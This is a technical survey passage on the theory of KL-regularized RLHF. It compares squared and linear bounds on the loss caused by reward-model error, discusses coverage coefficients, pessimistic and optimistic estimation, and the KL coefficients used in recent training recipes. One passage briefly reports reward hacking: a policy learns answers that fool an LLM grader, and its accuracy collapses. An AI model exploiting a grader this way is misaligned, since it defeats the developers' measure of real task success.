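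The table compares the bounds at η = 1. The first two columns show the same error with and without an added constant of 0.4. The last column shows the two-response example, where the learned reward reverses a true gap of 0.2.

| | Three responses, Δ = (0.4, 0, −0.4) | Three responses, Δ = (0.8, 0.4, 0) | Two responses, spread 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (η/4)·osc(Δ)² | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| (η/2)·‖Δ‖∞² | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.020 |
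| (η/8)·osc(Δ)² | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Actual loss | 0.0520 | 0.0520 | 0.0199 |

The two-response example shows that 1/8 is the best possible constant. Its loss is (δ/2)·tanh(ηδ/4), and the ratio of this to ηδ²/8 approaches 1 as δ shrinks. At ηδ = 0.4 the ratio is 0.997. The variance reaches its maximum only if half the probability is on the most overrated response and half on the most underrated one, which is nearly true along the whole path in this example. In the three-response example, response B has an error in the middle of the range and about 30% of the probability, so the variance stays well below its maximum.

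With many prompts, the bound applies to each prompt separately, and the overall bound is η/8 times the average of osc(Δ)² over the prompts. Squaring gives more weight to errors concentrated on a few prompts. A spread of 1 on one prompt in a hundred, with no error on the rest, gives the same bound as a spread of 0.1 on every prompt, even though the average spread is ten times smaller in the first case.

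### Lemma 3.9

The spread treats all responses alike, including those that neither policy is likely to produce. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2024 analysis, instead weighted the error by a policy's probabilities, which suits statistics better because regression on sampled responses controls average squared errors and not the largest error. Their Lemma 3.9 concerns a policy π_γ somewhere on the path between π* and π̂. In the notation used here, it reads, for one prompt,

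J(π*) − J(π̂) = η·(E_{π_γ}[Δ²] − (E_{π_γ}[Δ])²) ≤ η·E_{π_γ}[Δ²].

The bracket is the variance of the error. As the previous section noted, the equality lacks a factor of γ, which does appear in the proof in the paper's appendix. The proof differentiates the loss with respect to the reward, evaluates the result at r + γΔ, and multiplies by the full error Δ. One factor in the product is then the partial error γΔ, so the square has a γ in front.

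The inequality still holds because γ is at most 1. For small errors γ is close to one half, so the expression in the printed equality is too large by a factor of about two. In the three-response example, γ is 0.51 and the variance at that point is 0.102.

The last step in the lemma replaces the variance with the mean squared error, which raises the bound only to 0.111 in this example. It can raise the bound far more if the learned reward is too high or too low on all responses, because the mean squared error includes this constant error even though it does not affect the optimized policy. Anyone who applies the lemma to a reward learned from comparisons should first subtract a suitable constant for each prompt.

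The omission does not affect the paper's main results, because a factor of two does not change how the loss scales with the reward error.

### Where earlier proofs lost the square

The regularized objective was already standard in practice when theorists began to analyze it, but their first bounds were linear in the reward error. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, modeled RLHF as a choice among responses under a KL penalty. They began with an exact formula for how much worse π̂ is than any comparison policy π. In the notation used here (they write η for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/η here), it is

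J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π̂).

With π = π*, the first two terms sum to E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ]. By the identity for the sum of the two divergences, this equals (1/η)·(KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂)). The last term cancels the KL(π*‖π̂) part, which leaves the loss, (1/η)·KL(π̂‖π*). In the example, the loss is 0.102 − 0.050 = 0.052.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier proofs are loose because they drop the KL term. They explain that the term cannot be positive, since π̂ maximizes the learned objective, and that earlier proofs replaced it with zero, leaving an ordinary reward-maximization problem.

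As the previous section showed, the bound is still squared after this step, and only weakens from (η/8)·osc(Δ)² to (η/4)·osc(Δ)². Conversely, keeping the term does not guarantee a squared bound. Xiong and colleagues keep it in the final statements of several theorems, where it is an unused negative term next to a linear one.

A proof loses the square if it doesn't use the fact that π̂ and π* are close. For a fixed dataset, Xiong and colleagues subtract an uncertainty margin from the learned reward, large enough that with high probability the resulting r̂ is at most the true reward r for every response. The term E_π̂[r̂ − r] is then at most zero. The other term, E_π[r − r̂], is at most twice the average margin under π. If the margin is 0.01 on every response, the bound is 0.02, however close π̂ and π* are.

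The terms were treated separately because r̂ and π̂ come from the same data, which makes the average of r̂ under π̂ hard to analyze. The method also improves on a bound based on the spread because it requires r̂ to be accurate only on the comparison policy's responses.

Their analysis of learning with fresh human feedback also misses the squared bound, for a different reason. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and the proof keeps the two averages together. The difference between them is the error in the weights times the difference between the average features of π̂ and π*. Both factors are small, which would give a square, but the proof replaces the difference in features with the largest uncertainty that any policy in a set of candidates can reach. That quantity shrinks as data accumulate, but the final bound does not use how close the KL penalty keeps π̂ to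 π*.

Starting from the exact formula, a single further step recovers the squared bound with the best constant. Let x be the L1 distance between π̂ and π*. The first two terms are at most x·osc(Δ)/2, and by Pinsker's inequality the KL term subtracts at least x²/(2η). So the loss is at most

x·osc(Δ)/2 − x²/(2η).

As a function of x, this is a downward-opening parabola with maximum (η/8)·osc(Δ)² at x = η·osc(Δ)/2. Moving the policy further increases the first term, but the KL term grows faster and eventually outweighs it. In this sense the diagnosis by Zhao and colleagues is right, and the KL term is useful provided that the proof also expresses the other terms as functions of the distance between the policies.

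The 2025 proof by Zhao and colleagues instead adds an uncertainty bonus b to the learned reward, so that with high probability the sum exceeds each response's true reward by between 0 and 2b. Earlier analyses of this method bounded the loss by 2·E_π̂[b], and the new one bounds it by 4η·E_π̂[b²]. With a bonus of 0.01 on every response and η = 1, the bound falls from 0.02 to 0.0004. The spread of the error is then at most 0.02, so the bound with the constant 1/8 would be 0.00005. With a uniform bonus, the new bound is therefore eight times weaker, but it requires the bonus to be small only on average over the responses of π̂.

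Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) report both a slow and a fast bound in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They compare RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without learning a separate reward. For n comparisons, they report a regularized loss of order √(d/n) for RLHF and ηd/n for DPO, where d is the number of reward features for RLHF and policy features for DPO. They attribute the results to smoothness and strong convexity.

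However, if RLHF ends with the exact Gibbs policy for its learned reward, its loss is a Bregman divergence of V and so is quadratic in the reward error. With a reward error of order √(d/n) on all responses, the loss would be of order ηd/n, the same as for DPO. Nika and colleagues restrict the policy to a family that is log-linear in given features, which may not contain the Gibbs policy for the learned reward. The slower rate must therefore come from that restriction or from a loose step in the proof, not from learning a reward first in itself.

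### Which steps hold for other penalties

Most of the argument does not depend on the KL divergence. Let h be any penalty that is strongly convex with constant α in some norm, and let V be its conjugate. The best policy for each reward is then unique, and the slopes of V are that policy's probabilities. The loss from training on r̂ is again the gap between V and its tangent, and by the lemma in *Online-to-PAC Conversions* it is at most

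(1/(2α))·‖Δ‖*²,

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm. To prove this, one compares the conditions for the best policies under the two rewards, uses strong convexity to limit the distance between the policies, and then follows the path between the rewards. None of these steps requires a formula for the best policy.

Three properties are specific to the KL penalty: the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times an exponential of the reward, the loss is exactly (1/η)·KL(π̂‖π*), and the curvature of V is η times a variance. With other penalties, the bound can depend on the number of responses, because α may shrink as that number grows. If the penalty is convex but not strongly convex, as with a multiple of the L1 distance from the reference policy, α is zero and the general bound gives no guarantee.

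## How small must the error be before the square helps?

The squared bound, (η/8)·osc(Δ)², grows with η, so it weakens as the penalty gets lighter and gives no guarantee without one. A linear bound, osc(Δ), holds for every η. The squared bound is smaller only when osc(Δ) is less than eight times the temperature 1/η, which has the same units as the reward.

### A bound that holds for any penalty

The previous section showed that the loss is at most E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ]. The average error under any policy lies between the smallest error and the largest, so

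J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] ≤ osc(Δ).

The first inequality holds whenever π̂ maximizes the learned objective, J(π) + E_π[Δ], because π̂ then scores at least as high on that objective as π* does. This is true for any penalty, so the bound also applies to training without one.

The next table returns to the two-response example, where the learned reward reverses a true gap of 0.2 and the error has a spread of δ = 0.4. The loss in this example is (δ/2)·tanh(ηδ/4), as derived earlier. The last column gives the largest loss that an error with this spread can cause, over all true rewards and reference policies.

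| η | η·osc(Δ) | Squared bound | Linear bound | Loss in the example | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 40 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.353 |

The squared bound is almost exact at η = 1, but at η = 100 it is ten times the actual loss and five times the linear bound.

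The last column has a closed form. Let x = η·osc(Δ) and a = x/(1 − e^(−x)). The largest possible loss is

(1/η)·(a − 1 − log a).

To derive the formula, let Y = exp(η·(Δ − min Δ)), which lies between 1 and e^x. Then η times the loss equals E_π*[Y·log Y]/E_π*[Y] − log E_π*[Y]. Because y·log y is convex, the loss for a given average of Y is largest when Y takes only its two extreme values. The worst average turns out to be a, and substituting it gives the formula. For small x, the formula reduces to the squared bound. For large x, it is approximately osc(Δ) − (1 + log x)/η, which approaches the linear bound. Neither bound can therefore be improved by a constant factor in its own regime.

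### From the quadratic to the linear regime

The change follows from the formula η·∫₀¹ t·Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt. At η = 1, the variance in this example stays near its maximum along the whole path, so the loss is proportional to η.

At η = 100, π* gives the better response nearly all the probability, so the variance starts close to zero. It stays there until the growing error has almost cancelled the true gap, near t = 0.5. The better response's probability then falls from 88% to 12% as t increases by 0.1, and afterwards the variance is close to zero again. The average error still rises by the full spread of 0.4, but almost all of the rise happens near t = 0.5, so the factor t in the integral halves it and the loss is 0.2. A larger η makes this drop sharper without increasing the loss.

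The largest possible loss comes from an error that barely reverses the true order. At η = 100, with equal reference probabilities and an error spread of 0.4, the loss is largest when the true gap is 0.363. The error turns this into a learned gap of 0.037 in the wrong direction. The order reverses at t = 0.91, and the trained policy gives the worse response a probability of 97.5%.

With many responses, the linear regime can begin at a larger error. Ji and colleagues show that when K responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the uncertainty concerns only a few of them, the loss from a mistake is the full gap once η times the gap exceeds about log K. Below that, the other responses together keep most of the probability. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and the learned reward overrates one of them by d. At ηd = 4, the trained policy gives that response a probability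 of 5%, and the loss is 4% of d. At ηd = 10, the probability is 96% and the loss is 64% of d. As η grows, an error on one rare response can therefore cause little loss over a wide range and then quickly move most of the probability to that response.

Making η very small keeps the loss quadratic, but it also leaves little to learn. If the learned reward is a constant, training returns the reference policy, and the error is the true reward itself with its sign reversed. The squared bound then becomes

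J(π*) − J(π_ref) ≤ (η/8)·osc(r)².

Liu proves a version of this for multi-step problems and concludes that no data is needed when regularization is very strong. So the squared law is most useful when η·osc(r) is well above 1, so that training changes the policy, and η·osc(Δ) is well below 8. Both conditions can hold only if the error is much smaller than the range of the true reward.

### Why a light penalty does not give a fast rate for plain reward

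Someone who cares only about true reward might hope to use the square anyway, by training with a penalty so light that π* is nearly the best unpenalized policy. The total shortfall then has two parts. Let a* be the response with the highest true reward and let L = log(1/π_ref(a*)). The greedy policy that always gives a* has J = r(a*) − L/η, and π* does at least as well. The loss from the reward error is at most (η/8)·osc(Δ)², and a policy's average reward is never below its J. Together these give

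r(a*) − E_π̂[r] ≤ L/η + (η/8)·osc(Δ)².

Increasing η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest at η = √(8L)/osc(Δ), where it equals

osc(Δ)·√(L/2).

The guarantee is linear in the error again. At this η, η·osc(Δ) equals √(8L), which is 2.4 if the reference policy gives the best response a probability of one half and 10.5 if the probability is one in a million. In the second case the guarantee is 2.6·osc(Δ), worse than the guarantee of osc(Δ) for training without a penalty.

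Getting close to the best reward requires a large η, no matter how good the analysis is. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and a true gap g, even the perfectly trained π* falls short of the best reward by g·σ(−ηg). The largest shortfall over all gaps is 0.278/η, so getting within ε of the best reward for every gap requires η to be at least 0.278/ε, or about 28 for ε = 0.01. With η of that order, the error must be of order ε, not √ε, to keep the second term of the bound below ε. Statistical errors typically shrink like 1/√n with n samples, so this takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, as without a penalty.

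Liu reaches the same conclusion for problems with many steps. The penalty weight there has to be about ε/(H·log|A|), where H is the effective number of steps and |A| is the number of actions. The number of samples needed then goes back to 1/ε².

The exception is when the true reward of the best response exceeds that of every other response by at least g. The shortfall of π* then shrinks like exp(−ηg), so η needs to grow only like log(1/ε)/g. But in this case, training without a penalty also loses nothing once the spread of the error is below g.

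### Penalty weights in recent training recipes

How a published KL coefficient converts into η depends on the training recipe. The usual RLHF recipe, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracts β times the KL divergence from the learned reward, so β is 1/η. Many recipes for reasoning models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. GRPO adds the KL term to the training loss instead, often after rescaling the rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of 16 sampled answers are correct, this division increases the gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 2. If only one of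 the 16 is correct, the gap becomes 4.1. In these examples, the same coefficient therefore acts like one that is two to four times smaller.

The coefficients vary widely. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) lists 0.05 for RLHF with a learned reward, normalized by a running mean and standard deviation. For rewards from an automatic check, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value and uses 1 as a stress test. DeepSeek used 0.001, and *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, used 0.0001. The last column of the table gives 8β, the spread below which the squared bound is smaller than the linear one, in the units of the reward after any rescaling.

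| Recipe | Reward | KL coefficient β | η = 1/β | Spread must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* | Automatic check | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* | Learned, normalized | 0.05 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Common value for checked answers | Automatic check | 0.04 | 25 | 0.32 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Mostly automatic checks | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
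| *Through the Valley* | Automatic check | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0008 |

Even these figures overstate the penalty in some recipes. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if training reaches the optimum each time, i rounds of this are equivalent to a single penalty toward the original reference with weight β/i, because each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(η·reward) and the exponents add. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only with automatic checks, ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds, which would raise η from 1,000 to 26,000. Real training stops short of each optimum, however, and in the 2026 paper's summarization experiments no reduction of β matched the results of resetting the reference.

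η is infinite when there is no KL term, as in the many reasoning recipes that Lambert described. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls removing the term common practice and reports that doing so caused neither over-optimization nor instability. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, explains that the term was removed because the policy moved far from the reference under GRPO even with the penalty, so keeping a copy of the reference model was not worth the computation. *DeepTool* (2026) and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) list a KL coefficient of 0.0 in their GRPO settings.

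Not all developers drop the KL penalty. The developers of Kimi K2 kept it for stability, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which carefully designed KL terms improve both reasoning and stability. In small experiments with policies trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. However, that term pulled the policy toward a recent snapshot of itself, so its weight of 0.04 does not correspond to a fixed 1/η.

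### Which regime do these figures suggest?

The other factor in the product is the size of the reward error. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, fitted ten scoring heads to the same data, about 50,000 preference pairs, on top of one shared language model. The variance across heads in the scores of preferred answers from four benchmark sets ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. Some of this variance could be harmless, since heads may differ by a constant on all answers to a prompt, but the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially across heads.

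A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2. If the errors on two answers were independent, they would typically differ by 2 to 3. This is only a rough guide to osc(Δ), because part of the disagreement may cancel between answers, the spread over all possible answers is larger than for a single pair, and comparing the heads cannot reveal errors that all ten share.

With η = 20, a difference of 2 to 3 makes η·osc(Δ) about 40 to 60, far into the linear regime. This calculation combines a coefficient from one paper with errors from another, and normalizing the rewards would change it. Under the normalization in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, the error would have to vary by less than 0.4 standard deviations of the reward across all responses to a prompt for the squared bound to be smaller, which is demanding for a model trained on noisy comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues themselves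 gave the KL term a weight of 1. With that weight, the same difference gives a product of only 2 to 3, and the squared bound is smaller.

An automatic checker that accepts one wrong answer makes an error of 1, so η·osc(Δ) is at least 25 at a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 1,000 at 0.001, before the rescaling, which at least doubles both values. On prompts where the checker never errs, the loss is zero in either regime. If it errs on 1% of prompts, always by accepting wrong answers, the linear bound on the average loss is 0.01, while the squared bound at η = 1,000 is 1.25, which is more than the range of the reward.

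A KL coefficient of 1 would put these recipes in the quadratic regime, but it would also limit how much they could improve the policy. With a 0/1 reward and no rescaling, the ideal policy π* would raise a success rate of 10% to only 23%. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that training stagnated at this coefficient, even though the penalty pulled toward the best model so far rather than the original one.

The KL penalty can still help in practice. In the experiments on gradient regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school math problems. With a rule-based reward, it reached 72.9% accuracy without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, training without the penalty lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with it raised accuracy to 55.5%.

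An answer that fools such a grader can have an error of up to 4, so the squared bound would be the smaller one only with a coefficient above 0.5, again before any rescaling. The penalty more likely helped there by keeping the policy close to answers that the grader scores accurately, which is the first of the two reasons Rafailov and colleagues gave for the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary when answers can be checked automatically, because developers then need no learned reward.

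## On which responses must the reward estimate be accurate?

Fitting a reward to data can control its average error on the responses in the data, which usually come from the reference policy π_ref. But the loss, η·∫₀¹ t·Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt, depends on the errors under the policies π_t between π* and π̂. These policies may frequently produce a response that π_ref almost never produces. An error on that response can dominate the loss while barely changing the average error on the data.

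### Three errors that look alike in the data

Suppose π_ref gives two common responses a probability of 0.4995 each and a rare response a probability of 0.001. The table compares three reward-estimation errors, each with a mean square of about 0.001 under π_ref.

| Error | Loss at η = 1 | Loss at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All true rewards are 0, and the learned reward is 0.032 too high on one common response and 0.032 too low on the other | 0.0005 | 0.0048 |
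| The rare response has a true reward of 1 and the others 0, but the learned reward is 0 for all three | 0.0007 | 0.313 |
| All true rewards are 0, but the learned reward of the rare response is 1 | 0.0010 | 0.643 |

At η = 1, the loss in every row is roughly (η/2)·0.001, as it would be if only the errors under π_ref mattered. At η = 10, the errors on the rare response in the second and third rows cause 66 and 135 times as much loss as the errors on the common ones. This is because a Gibbs policy computed with a reward of 1 on the rare response gives it a probability of 95.7%, as in the earlier example of one overrated response among 1,000. That policy is π* in the second row and π̂ in the third.

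Rating more responses from π_ref helps only slowly. If we rate 1,000 responses drawn from π_ref, there is a 37% chance that the rare response is not among them.

### How far the penalty lets a probability move

Suppose all rewards, true and learned, lie between 0 and B. The Gibbs policy for the true reward satisfies

π*(a)/π_ref(a) = exp(η·r(a))/Z.

Z is the average of exp(η·r) under π_ref, so it lies between 1 and exp(ηB). The ratio therefore lies between exp(−ηB) and exp(ηB), as do the ratios for π̂ and every policy on the path between them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out that no such bound holds without the penalty, where the best policy can put all its probability on one response.

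For B = 1, the largest possible ratio is 2.72 at η = 1 and 22,026 at η = 10. A policy comes near this limit only if good responses are rare under π_ref. The next table shows the ratio for a good response when good responses have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. The first column gives the total probability of good responses under π_ref.

| Reference probability of good responses | Ratio at η = 1 | Ratio at η = 10 |
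|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | 2.71 | 957 |
| 0.000001 | 2.72 | 21,552 |

So if one in ten reference answers is already good, π* raises their probability at most tenfold, however light the penalty.

The limit on the ratio gives a bound in terms of the errors under π_ref. Under any policy on the path, the average squared error is at most exp(ηB) times its value under π_ref, and the variance is no larger than the average squared error. Hence

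J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2)·exp(ηB)·E_{π_ref}[Δ²].

In the third row of the earlier table, this gives 0.0014 at η = 1, where the loss is 0.0010. At η = 10 it gives 110, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Coefficients of coverage

Theorists replace the factor exp(ηB) with coefficients that depend on the problem. These coefficients measure coverage, also called concentrability, through either probabilities or rewards.

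The simplest coefficient is the largest ratio π(a)/π_ref(a) over all policies π, prompts and responses. Since one of these policies always gives the rarest response, the coefficient equals one over the smallest reference probability. For language models it can easily exceed 10³⁰, because a 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) also consider a local version, which takes the maximum only over policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2ηB. These include every Gibbs policy for a bounded reward, but also many policies that no such reward could produce. In the rare-response example at η = 1, one of them gives the rare response a probability of 39%, so the coefficient is 386, although no Gibbs policy raises that response's probability by more than a factor of 2.72.

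A different coefficient, D², accounts for the fact that a learned reward can be accurate on responses missing from its training data. Developers choose the learned reward from a class of candidates, such as the functions a given network can represent. D² is the smallest number such that, for any two candidates, their squared difference on any single response is at most D² times their average squared difference under π_ref. If D² is small, two candidates that nearly agree on the data must nearly agree on every response.

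When the class allows any reward for each response, agreement on the common responses does not limit the error on the rare one, and D² is 1/0.001 = 1,000. If the reward is instead an unknown weight times a known feature, which equals 1 and −1 on the two common responses and 3 on the rare one, the error on the rare response is always three times as large as on a common one. D² is then only 8.9, and an average squared error of 0.001 under π_ref would limit the error on the rare response to 0.095. Zhao and colleagues note that for rewards linear in d features, some reference policy has a D² of order d, although the policy that developers start from need not be that one.

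If the data are comparisons, the definition must ignore the arbitrary constant for each prompt. It therefore uses the variance of the difference between two candidates under π_ref, and allows a shift of one constant per prompt in the single-response term.

Both kinds of coefficient have a weaker version that measures only how well π_ref covers the best policy π*. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines C^π* as the largest ratio π*(a)/π_ref(a), and D²_π* as the average of the per-response coefficient over responses from π*. In general, neither is within a constant factor of the other. The table gives all four coefficients for the example, with one prompt, η = 10 and no restriction on the rewards.

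| Coefficient | All true rewards are 0 | The rare response has a true reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio over all policies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| D² | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C^π* | 1 | 957 |
| D²_π* | 3 | 957 |

When all true rewards are 0, π* equals π_ref, so π_ref covers π*. A method whose data requirements depend only on the coverage of π* would do well in this case, but a method that overestimates the reward of the rare response could still lose 0.643.

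### Collecting data twice

One remedy is the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues (2024), which uses π_ref only for a rough estimate and then collects more data from a policy closer to π*.

In the first stage, people rate about η²D² responses from π_ref, up to factors for the reward range and the logarithm of the class size. Developers fit a first reward r̂₀ to these ratings by least squares. The average squared error of such a fit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so here it is about 1/(η²D²). By the definition of D², the squared error on any response is at most D² times this average, or about 1/η², so the error is at most about 1/η.

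In the second stage, people rate about η/ε responses from the Gibbs policy for r̂₀, where ε is the loss that developers will accept. Developers then fit the final reward r̂ to all the ratings from both stages. Every reward between r and r̂ is within 1/η of r, and so within 2/η of r̂₀. Its difference from r̂₀ therefore varies by at most 4/η across responses, so the probability of any response under its Gibbs policy is within a factor of e⁴, about 55, of the probability under the Gibbs policy for r̂₀. The final loss is therefore at most a constant times η times the average squared error on the second-stage responses, and that average is about ε/η.

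The two-stage method needs on the order of η²D² + η/ε ratings, while the one-stage method, which relies on π_ref alone, needs about D²·η/ε. With η = 10, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 200,000 ratings for the two-stage method and 100 million for the one-stage method. The two-stage method needs fewer because its rough first estimate only has to reduce η·osc(Δ) to about 2, which is inside the quadratic regime. The number of ratings needed for that first estimate does not grow as ε shrinks.

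The paper also argues that the scheme is practical because it needs only one intermediate policy, and collecting human feedback while a model is changing is expensive. The scheme still depends on D², so π_ref has to cover every response on which the candidate rewards might disagree.

### Rating uncertain responses too low

Developers who cannot collect new data can guard against reward error by underestimating the reward of responses they know little about. KL-PCB, the method in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues that defines D²_π*, does this by subtracting an uncertainty margin Γ from the fitted reward, as does the method of Xiong and colleagues for fixed data. The margin is larger for responses that the data cover poorly. With high probability, the error Δ of the reduced reward lies between −2Γ and 0 on every response.

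To see why the sign helps, apply the earlier rule for averages along the path to Δ²:

d/dt E_{π_t}[Δ²] = η·Cov_{π_t}(Δ², Δ).

The covariance of two quantities is half the average product of their differences between two independent draws, a and a′, from the policy. Since Δ(a)² − Δ(a′)² factors into a difference and a sum,

Cov_{π_t}(Δ², Δ) = ½·E[(Δ(a) − Δ(a′))²·(Δ(a) + Δ(a′))].

The squared factor is never negative. If Δ ≤ 0 on every response, the sum is never positive, so the average squared error falls along the path and is largest at π*. Using the fact that a variance is at most the average square,

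J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·∫₀¹ t·E_{π_t}[Δ²] dt ≤ (η/2)·E_{π*}[Δ²].

The intermediate policies no longer appear, so π_ref needs to cover only π*. The paper's proof has η in place of η/2, as in Lemma 3.9.

The argument works for the average squared error but not for the variance, whose derivative depends on whether the errors are skewed upward or downward. For example, shifting the error (0.4, 0, −0.4) from the earlier three-response example down by 0.4 gives (0, −0.4, −0.8), which has the same effect and is never positive. Along the path, the average square of the shifted error falls from 0.385 to 0.300 while its variance rises, as shown in the earlier table for this error.

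As this example suggests, subtracting the error's largest value from the learned reward makes the error nonpositive everywhere without changing the trained policy. The bound therefore formally applies to every learned reward, but its size depends on how large the shifted error is on the responses of π*. When all true rewards are 0 and η = 10, a learned reward that underrates the rare response by 1 and is correct on the others needs no shift. The bound is 0.005 and the loss is 0.0001. If the learned reward overrates the rare response by 1, the shift produces errors of −1 on the common responses. The bound rises to 5 and the loss to 0.643, over 6,000 times the loss from underrating.

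Substituting the margins into the bound gives a loss of at most 2η·E_{π*}[Γ²]. Γ² is proportional to the coefficient for the response and to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so the loss is of order η·D²_π*/n. To reach a loss of ε, KL-PCB needs about η·D²_π*/ε samples, ignoring logarithms and the size of the class. Earlier analyses achieved the 1/ε rate or dependence on π* alone, but not both.

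A pessimistic reward does not help when π* puts substantial probability on poorly covered responses. If the best response is rare and missing from the data, its learned reward stays at 0 under pessimism, and the loss at η = 10 is still 0.313. With a fixed dataset, a factor of C^π* in the number of samples is provably unavoidable in the worst case.

### Rating uncertain responses too high

If the model's own responses can receive new ratings, the opposite adjustment is better. The same derivative shows why. If Δ ≥ 0 on every response, the average squared error rises along the path and is largest at its end:

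J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2)·E_π̂[Δ²].

The bound depends only on errors under π̂, the policy that developers have and can sample from. KL-UCB, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, uses this property. In each round it samples a response from the Gibbs policy for the reward plus the bonus b, described in the section on strong convexity, and records the rating. The bound above halves the earlier limit on the loss in a round, to 2η·E_π̂[b²]. Because the rated response comes from the same policy, the bonuses shrink on the responses that contribute to the loss.

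For a small set of unrelated responses, b² for each response is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of times it has appeared. Its contributions to the total loss therefore follow the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches only 9.8 after 10,000 appearances. Without the square, the Nth term would be 1/√N and the sum would be 199. Because the error is squared, the cumulative loss, or regret, over T rounds grows like log T instead of √T.

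For general classes of rewards, the eluder dimension d replaces the number of responses. It measures how much two candidate rewards that agree on past responses can still disagree on the next one, summed over the worst possible sequence of T responses. KL-UCB has a regret bound of order η·d·log(N·T), where N is the number of candidate rewards, with no assumption about what π_ref covers. For K unrelated responses, this bound grows with K². Ji and colleagues (2026) reduce it to order η·K·log²T when η is at most √(T/K). For larger η, their bound is of order √(KT·log T), the same as without a penalty.

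KL-UCB would succeed in the case where KL-PCB fails. Once the estimates for the two common responses settle near 0 while the rare response still has an optimistic reward of 1, the policy at η = 10 gives the rare response a probability of about 96%. If that response is the best one, the policy already favors it. If it is worthless, the method loses about 0.64 in each round until the estimate is corrected.

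### Sampling without any adjustment

Margins and bonuses are hard to compute for large models, and Wu and colleagues show that learning can succeed without them. In each round of their online method, the model draws one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, a person compares the two, and developers refit the reward and train the policy on it without adjusting it. Wu and colleagues call this approach greedy sampling.

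The method works because the KL penalty forces some exploration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy gives every response at least exp(−η) times its reference probability. At η = 1, the policy therefore samples each response at least about 37% as often as the reference does, even if the learned reward is wrong. At η = 10, the guaranteed fraction is only 0.0045%, and the rare response in the example could appear as seldom as once in 22 million draws.

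Wu and colleagues prove a regret that grows like log T for the online method and a sample requirement of order 1/ε for fixed data. Their results also cover preferences that do not come from a reward, such as cyclic ones. For such preferences, the best policy is the equilibrium of a game between two policies. This policy is still proportional to π_ref times the exponential of a bounded score, so the same limits on the probabilities hold.

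The regret bound of Wu and colleagues still contains the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it for a greedy method that learns from ratings, and extend the result to comparisons. In their proof, the loss in round t is at most η times the average squared error under some policy on the path. Any two Gibbs policies for rewards between 0 and 1 give a response probabilities that differ by at most a factor of exp(2η). Each past round therefore tested the reward on every response that matters now, with at least exp(−2η) of the current probability. Averaging over the past rounds limits the current squared error to about exp(2η)/t, and summing over t gives a regret of order

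η·exp(2η)·log T·log(N·T).

The bound replaces the eluder dimension with exp(2η)·log T, which is an improvement only under a heavy penalty. For K unrelated responses, the eluder dimension is of order K·log T, so this general bound is smaller than KL-UCB's general bound when η is below about ½·log K, or 3.5 for a thousand responses. The specialized bound of Ji and colleagues is smaller than both in this setting.

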